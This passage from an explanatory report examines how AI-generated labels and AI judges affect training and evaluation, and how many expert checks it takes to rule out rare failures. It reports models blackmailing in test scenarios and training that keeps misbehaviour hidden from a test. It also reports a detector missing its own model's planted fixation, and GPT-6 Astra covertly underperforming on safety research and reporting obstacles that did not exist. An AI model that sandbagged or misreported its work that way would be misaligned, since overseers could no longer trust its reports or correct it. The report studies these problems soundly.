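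Kutasov and colleagues also ran a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour to see what generalised. Training on scenarios like the test had nearly eliminated misbehaviour on the test, but it did not improve results on the broader assessment. The model trained on advice had the best overall score. Anthropic saw a similar pattern in its released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on the artificial scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Training on examples close to a test can therefore stop the test from detecting misbehaviour that still occurs elsewhere.

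The researchers also trained models on AI-written documents instead of conversations. Some discussed Claude's constitution, and others were stories about AIs that behave well. None of the stories was about blackmail, yet a large set of documents and stories reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. Models also learned facts about their constitution better from documents than from the same information in chat form.

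Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on such documents, which discussed a specification of intended behaviour, and then fine-tuned the models on example conversations. Two models fine-tuned on identical conversations could adopt different values if their documents had described different specifications. This suggests that a model may learn more from a small set of expensive examples if cheap documents have first explained the reasons behind them.

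### When the labeller also marks the result

The table brings these experiments together. For comparisons between human and AI labels, it gives the number in each version.

| Work | Human labels | AI labels | Outcome | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, summaries | 92,000 | 92,000 | No significant difference | People |
| Sharma and colleagues | None | 41,000 | No better than imitating the labeller's answers | The AI model that gave the labels |
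| Tao and Li | 50,000 to train the labeller | 50,000 | Slightly better than 50,000 human labels | Reward models and GPT-4 |
| Galatolo and Beloucif, DPO | 500 | 50,000 | Usually better than 1,000 original labels, worse than 2,500 | AI judge, with a small human check |
| Bai and colleagues | 135,000, helpfulness only | 183,000, harmlessness only | Less harmful at equal helpfulness | Crowd workers |
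| Tülu 3 | None | 270,000 | Best of five open datasets | Tests checked automatically |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | A small verified set | 26 million pairs | Top scores on seven tests | Existing labelled pairs |
| Geng and colleagues | None | Pairs ordered by model size | Matched Tülu 3 | 11 standard tests |
| Kutasov and colleagues, advice | None | 3 million tokens of AI-written text | Misbehaviour fell from 22% to 1% | Automated tests |

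An evaluation is circular if the judge that supplied the training labels also scores the trained model. Suppose training improves a model's answers by 1 point but also adds a habit that the judge wrongly rewards with 2 points. The judge would score the new answers 3 points higher and pick them 95% of the time, while a person without this bias would pick them 73% of the time. A different AI judge that wrongly rewards the habit with only 1 point would pick them 88% of the time, so changing the judge helps only to the extent that the two judges' biases differ.

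The risk has grown with the use of AI judges. Lambert describes how developers first built tools to collect cheap preferences, and how these tools later became a standard way to evaluate models and then to reward them during training. A developer can easily end up using the same judge for all three tasks.

The choice of dataset can also hide the problem. Galatolo and Beloucif had a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model label pairs from three datasets. It agreed with 90% of the labels in one and 71% in another, both labelled by GPT-4, but with only 47% in the third, which people had labelled. The 47% may be partly due to a poor prompt, since PaLM 2 Large had agreed with people on about 70% of pairs from the same collection. Still, a developer who checked the Qwen model only against the first dataset would conclude that it was an excellent judge.

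Tests with fixed answers avoid this circularity, but they cover only tasks whose answers someone can write down in advance. The blackmail tests partly avoid it. Claude wrote the training data and an automated process assessed the results, but whether a model sends a threatening message is much less a matter of taste than whether an answer is helpful.

Human raters are a better check, but they aren't neutral. In Lee and colleagues' study, much of the credit they gave both trained models was for writing longer summaries. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compared scores for individual answers with direct choices between the same answers, and the two disagreed in 60% of comparisons, for both human and AI labellers. The study also found that the form of feedback used in training strongly affected how the finished models scored. An evaluation can therefore favour a model simply because it uses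 the same form of feedback as the training labels, even when the raters are human.

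## What if the expensive labels are wrong too, or the failures are rare?

All the savings calculations so far assume that the expert's verdict is true. Prediction-powered inference, for example, corrects an AI judge's average to match the experts'. If the experts are wrong, the result is a precise estimate of the wrong number. Random mistakes by the experts average out, but comparing the two sets of labels won't reveal mistakes that experts and AI judges share.

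### Why agreement can't reveal a shared mistake

Suppose an expert and an AI judge each mark 100 answers as safe or unsafe, and they disagree on 18. Exactly one of them is wrong about each of those 18. On the other 82, they are either both right or both wrong. If D is the share of answers on which they disagree and S the share on which both are wrong, their error rates satisfy

$$e_{\text{expert}} + e_{\text{judge}} = D + 2S$$

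The comparison measures D but not S. The two error rates average 9% if S is zero and 29% if S is 20%, but the verdicts we observe are the same in both cases.

A common way around this is to assume that the labellers' mistakes are independent. Two labellers who are each right with probability a then agree a² + (1 − a)² of the time, so 82% agreement implies that each is 90% accurate. Suppose, however, that a fifth of the answers recommend a drug dose that textbooks list as safe but a later trial found harmful. The experts learned from the textbooks, and the judge was trained on text by people who had read them. Each labeller labels these answers safe 90% of the time and is right on 90% of the others. They still agree on 82% of all answers, but each is 74% accurate.

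More labellers who learned the same thing would repeat the mistake. Measured outcomes, such as what happened to patients who took that dose, can reveal it because they don't depend on the labellers' beliefs.

In practice, agreement is often below 82%. The two physicians in the Japanese health study agreed on 75.6% of items, and agreement about the quality of research can be even lower. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine AI systems 15 open scientific problems and had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra grade the 135 papers they produced. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, scientists agreed with its judgments of scientific quality in about two-thirds of cases. GPT-6 Astra was also one of the nine systems, and it wrote 11 of the 21 papers that it judged to have broken no rules.

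### Experts judging research proposals

Correct labels are especially hard to define when the task is to judge a research plan that nobody has carried out yet. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 proposals for safety research, all written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

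Before the discussions, researchers choosing between two proposals agreed with each other 53% of the time, barely more than chance. After the discussions, they agreed 68% of the time on judgements that a researcher had marked as "strong" confidence. Agreement was 49% across all judgements after the discussions, and 59% on strong-confidence judgements before them. The strong-confidence figures come from only 65 to 76 comparisons.

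If each pair has a correct answer and the researchers make independent mistakes, 53% agreement means that each researcher is right 62% of the time, and 68% agreement means 80%. By the (1 − 2q)² rule, a label that is right 80% of the time carries about six times as much information as one that is right 62% of the time. But fewer than a fifth of the comparisons passed the confidence filter.

Baig and colleagues also used transcripts of the discussions to work out why the researchers disagreed. About 37% of disagreements came from problems that more care or better writing might fix, such as misreading a proposal or not knowing about earlier work. Another 23% came from different factual expectations, such as whether a technique would work in new situations, and an experiment could settle many of those. In 21% of cases the researchers weighted importance, novelty and ease of execution differently,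 and no experiment can show how much each should count.

For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least 2 points apart. They estimate that other researchers agree with these labels 77% of the time, but that estimate often combines scores from two people, one for each proposal. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

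The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, and the others scored as low as 41%. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so most of the models were indistinguishable from chance. Some mistakes were systematic. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 points. Models also tended to favour the proposal that answered the original question more directly, despite instructions not to focus on this. Fable 5 matched 69% of the labels when the proposals answered different questions, which implies it matched only about a quarter of the 18 labels where both answered the same question.

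General ability predicted these scores poorly. Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

Errors in the expert labels explain only a little of the models' poor results. If those labels are about 87% accurate, as 77% agreement would imply, a perfect judge would agree with 87% of them, and a judge that agrees with 60% is right about 64% of the time. The second judge's correlation with the expert labels is only about 0.2, so using it could reduce the number of expert labels needed to estimate an average by at most 4%. A developer who used it to choose the best of many proposals could end up with those that most closely match the question's wording.

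The 77% figure also comes from pairs chosen because somebody had a strong opinion about them. On ordinary pairs, the researchers agreed about as often as they would by chance, so there was hardly any shared expert judgement for an AI judge to learn.

The experts also spent only about six minutes on each proposal and another four discussing it. One reader of the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. A model that disagrees with a hurried expert may be right, and only the outcome of the research could show whether it is.

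### Choosing among answers with a few trusted labels

If hurried expert labels are unreliable, a developer could instead buy very few labels and check each one thoroughly, for example by giving a panel a full day to investigate. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2017), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, studied how much such a small set can help when most of the other data is bad. They assume that a fraction α of a large dataset is genuine and that the rest can be anything, including data an adversary designed to mislead. They call learning from this dataset together with a small trusted one semi-verified learning.

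When the fraction α of the data that is genuine is less than half, the untrusted data alone isn't enough to identify the right answer. For example, if ten groups of raters each consistently follow their own standard and only one group uses the developer's, the labels don't show which group that is. The algorithm can still narrow the possibilities to a list of roughly 1/α candidates, at least one of which is close to the truth. The developer then uses the trusted labels to choose from the list.

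Choosing between candidates takes few trusted labels. As in the earlier example of weighted averages, suppose each label is a noisy reading of d numbers, with a standard deviation of at most σ in any direction. To compare two candidates, the developer counts how many trusted labels fall nearer to each. If one candidate is exactly right and the other is at least 4σ away, each label falls nearer to the wrong one at most 20% of the time, and the majority of 15 labels is wrong at most 0.4% of the time. With ten candidates, the right one therefore wins the majority against each of the other nine with a probability of at least 96%, provided they are all at least 4σ away. For 100 candidates, 25 labels are enough to give the same probability. The number of trusted labels needed doesn't depend on d.

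The weakness is that even the best candidate on the list is guaranteed only to be within about σ/√α of the truth, ignoring a constant and a logarithmic factor. If a tenth of the data is genuine (α = 0.1), that is more than 3σ. Averaging n trusted labels alone gives an error of about σ√(d/n), which is smaller once n exceeds αd. With d = 10,000 numbers to estimate and α = 0.1, the untrusted data therefore helps a developer who has fewer than about 1,000 trusted labels. With 100 numbers, the threshold is about 10, fewer than the 15 labels used to choose from the list.

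The guarantee also requires the genuine data to be a random sample from the same source as the trusted labels. An AI judge that is right about 80% of pairs doesn't necessarily meet this condition with α = 0.8. If it always prefers the longer answer, its correct labels are all on pairs where the longer answer is better, so they are not a random sample. Labels from many different raters, some of them reliable throughout, fit the theory better. The theory also covers only problems with convex losses, such as fitting a linear model, which excludes training a neural network. And if the trusted experts believe the textbook's mistake about the drug dose, their labels will favour a candidate that repeats it.

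### Proving that failures are rare

Even perfectly correct labels can mislead a developer who looks only at the average score. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) compare two self-driving models trained to imitate people. Model A predicts ordinary driving on wide roads slightly better than model B but responds worse to rare hazards. Hazards hardly affect the average, so A scores better even though it is far more dangerous.

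Many theoretical guarantees don't rule out a single catastrophic error. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, explains that retraining on new data as it arrives limits only the average loss. Similarly, some methods in which AI systems debate each other guarantee honesty in all but a small fraction of cases.

To show directly that failures are rare, a developer can have experts check a random sample. If a model fails at a rate e, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives n ≈ 3/e. The table uses ProMedical's price of $4 a label:

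| Failure rate to rule out with 95% confidence | Cases checked, with no failures | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | $1,200 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | $12,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | $120,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | $12 million |

If the sample contains one failure, ruling out the same rate takes about 4.7/e cases instead.

Errors in the expert labels matter more for rare failures than for averages. If experts miss 30% of failures at random, ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,280 cases. If they wrongly flag 1% of safe answers, a sample of 3,000 will produce about 30 false alarms, and someone has to investigate each one. A larger sample won't reveal a kind of failure that all the experts overlook.

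Cheap labels are very good at finding failures. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is dangerous, and an AI judge flags 2% of all answers, including 90% of the dangerous ones. Then 4.5% of the flagged answers are dangerous, so experts who check only those find a failure about once every 22 answers instead of once every 1,000. The developer can use these examples to fix the model.

Cheap labels can also help show that failures are rare, but only if the developer knows what share of failures the judge catches. Suppose the judge catches at least 90% of failures and flags 2% of answers. If 1 in 1,000 answers were failures, at least 4.5% of the flagged answers would be failures. Checking 66 flagged answers and finding no failures would therefore rule out an overall failure rate that high with 95% confidence, using 98% fewer checks than random sampling.

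The 90% is hard to establish. To show it with 95% confidence, the judge would have to catch 29 out of 29 known failures, and finding that many by sampling answers from normal use would take about 29,000 expert checks. The developer can write dangerous answers or provoke the model into producing them, but the judge may catch these more easily than failures that occur in normal use. Without a reliable estimate of the share the judge catches, the developer also has to check answers it didn't flag. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 among those takes another 3,000 checks.

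Some detectors are worst at finding the flaws of the model they were built from. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes an experiment by Fornasiere and colleagues with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activations. They made one oracle from a model with a hidden fixation on Italian food and another from a model fixated on military submarines. Each oracle caught the other model's fixation but often missed its own. The same pattern appeared in 20 models that each had a secret word. A developer who checks a model with a copy of itself could have this problem, so a judge from a different model family may be safer.

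OpenAI's researchers noticed that when GPT-6 Astra worked on safety research, it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. Their automated monitors had not flagged this as misalignment. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* reports that they then gave the model matched coding tasks. It met about 10% of the hidden criteria when the task was described as safety research and 16% when it was described as work on capabilities. The researchers had no evidence that the model was doing this strategically. The experiment measured the model's own work rather than its judgements of other models, but it shows that developers can't assume a model will perform as well on safety tasks as on ordinary ones.

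UK AISI also asks whether developers could limit the damage from the rarest failures, because nobody can afford enough expert checks to rule them out. A model might decline cases where it is uncertain, or the system around it might restrict its actions so that a mistake does less harm.

### Counting requirements as well as examples

Random sampling is also a slow way to find failures that happen only in unusual situations. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 involves a person at risk of suicide, and a chatbot handles a tenth of these badly. Experts would have to check about 300,000 random conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If they looked only at conversations with people at risk, they would need to check 29 for the same chance.

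Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua build a general theory around such separate tests, called Aligned-PAC learning after "probably approximately correct" learning, the standard theory of how many examples a learner needs. Each requirement has its own loss function, its own distribution of examples, and a threshold τ for the highest acceptable average loss. A model gains nothing by doing better than a threshold, so being more helpful with recipes can't make up for mishandling people at risk.

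The requirements used in training are only some of those that matter. The theory treats all of them as a population and asks whether a model that satisfies the training requirements will also satisfy the others. If r is the model's average loss on a requirement, its score R is the average of

$$\big(\max\{r-\tau,\,0\}\big)^2$$

over requirements. The misalignment gap is R for the whole population minus R for the training requirements.

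The simplest way to estimate the gap is to draw N requirements from each group and test the model on k new examples of each. To get within ε of the true gap with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to use

$$N = \frac{8\ln(4/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}, \qquad k = \frac{1}{\epsilon}$$

both rounded up. For an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, N is 3,506 and k is 10. Testing both groups takes 70,120 labelled examples, which would cost about $280,000 at $4 each.

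Testing more requirements reduces the sampling noise but not the bias that a small k introduces. Suppose a model fails exactly half the time on a requirement whose threshold is one half, so it just passes. In ten tests it may fail six or seven times by chance, which counts as a violation. Failing only three or four times counts as zero violation, so it doesn't offset the high counts. The measured violation therefore averages 0.0125 instead of zero, however many such requirements the developer tests.

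An error of 0.1 is also large on this scale, since a model that exceeded every threshold by 10 percentage points would have an R of only 0.01. Estimating the gap to within 0.01 by this method takes about 70 million examples, because the total grows with 1/ε³.

Their multilevel estimator reduces this growth to 1/ε². It starts with many coarse assessments that use one example per requirement, then estimates how much the result would change with two examples, four, eight and so on. It estimates each change, called a correction, by comparing the result from a full set of examples with the average result from its two halves. Suppose the threshold is 0.2 and a model fails one of four tests. The full set has a failure rate of 0.25 and a squared violation of 0.0025. The half with the failure has a rate of 0.5 and a squared violation of 0.09, and the other half has no violation, so the halves average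 0.045. The correction is 0.0025 − 0.045 = −0.0425.

Adding the average corrections to the coarse estimate gives the same expected result as testing every requirement on the largest number of examples. The corrections vary less as the sets get larger, so the developer needs fewer of the expensive corrections. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that no method can reduce the number of examples needed in the worst case by more than a constant factor.

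That constant factor is large. With the numbers in the proof, the multilevel method takes about 4 million examples to reach an error of 0.1, nearly 60 times as many as the simple method. It needs fewer only when the error is below about 0.0015, at which point both methods need about 20 billion. A less cautious analysis might lower these figures, but for now the result is mainly of theoretical interest.

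Showing that serious violations are rare takes far fewer examples than measuring the gap. The developer draws requirements at random, tests each on a fixed number of examples, and accepts the model only if it passes them all. Suppose a violation is serious when the model exceeds a requirement's threshold by more than 10 percentage points. Showing with 95% confidence that at most 1% of requirements are seriously violated takes 600 requirements with 35 examples each, or 21,000 examples. The 3/e rule alone would give 300 requirements, but the developer needs twice as many because 35 examples guarantee only a 50% chance of catching a serious violation. A model that only just meets its thresholds will probably fail by chance. If the developer then changes the model, the new version needs a fresh sample.

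A margin of 10 points is far too wide for dangerous failures. If a requirement allows no failures, you need 693 examples for at least a 50% chance of detecting a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. With separate examples for each of 600 requirements, you need more than 400,000 examples.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also describe a way to train a model that meets many requirements. Their method repeatedly trains a new model, giving more weight to the requirements that earlier ones violated. After training, it picks one of the models at random for each task. With 100 requirements and a comfortable margin of 0.1, their bound requires about 24,000 training runs. The bound covers only the requirements used in training. The main question they leave open is how many requirements a developer must train on before the method also works for new ones.

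Every guarantee also depends on where the requirements come from. A thousand variations on one requirement may leave another part of the task untested. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest having an AI agent propose requirements and search for missing ones, but warn that the agent may share blind spots with the model it is testing. If the agent never proposes a test for some kind of failure, drawing more requirements from it won't reveal that failure.
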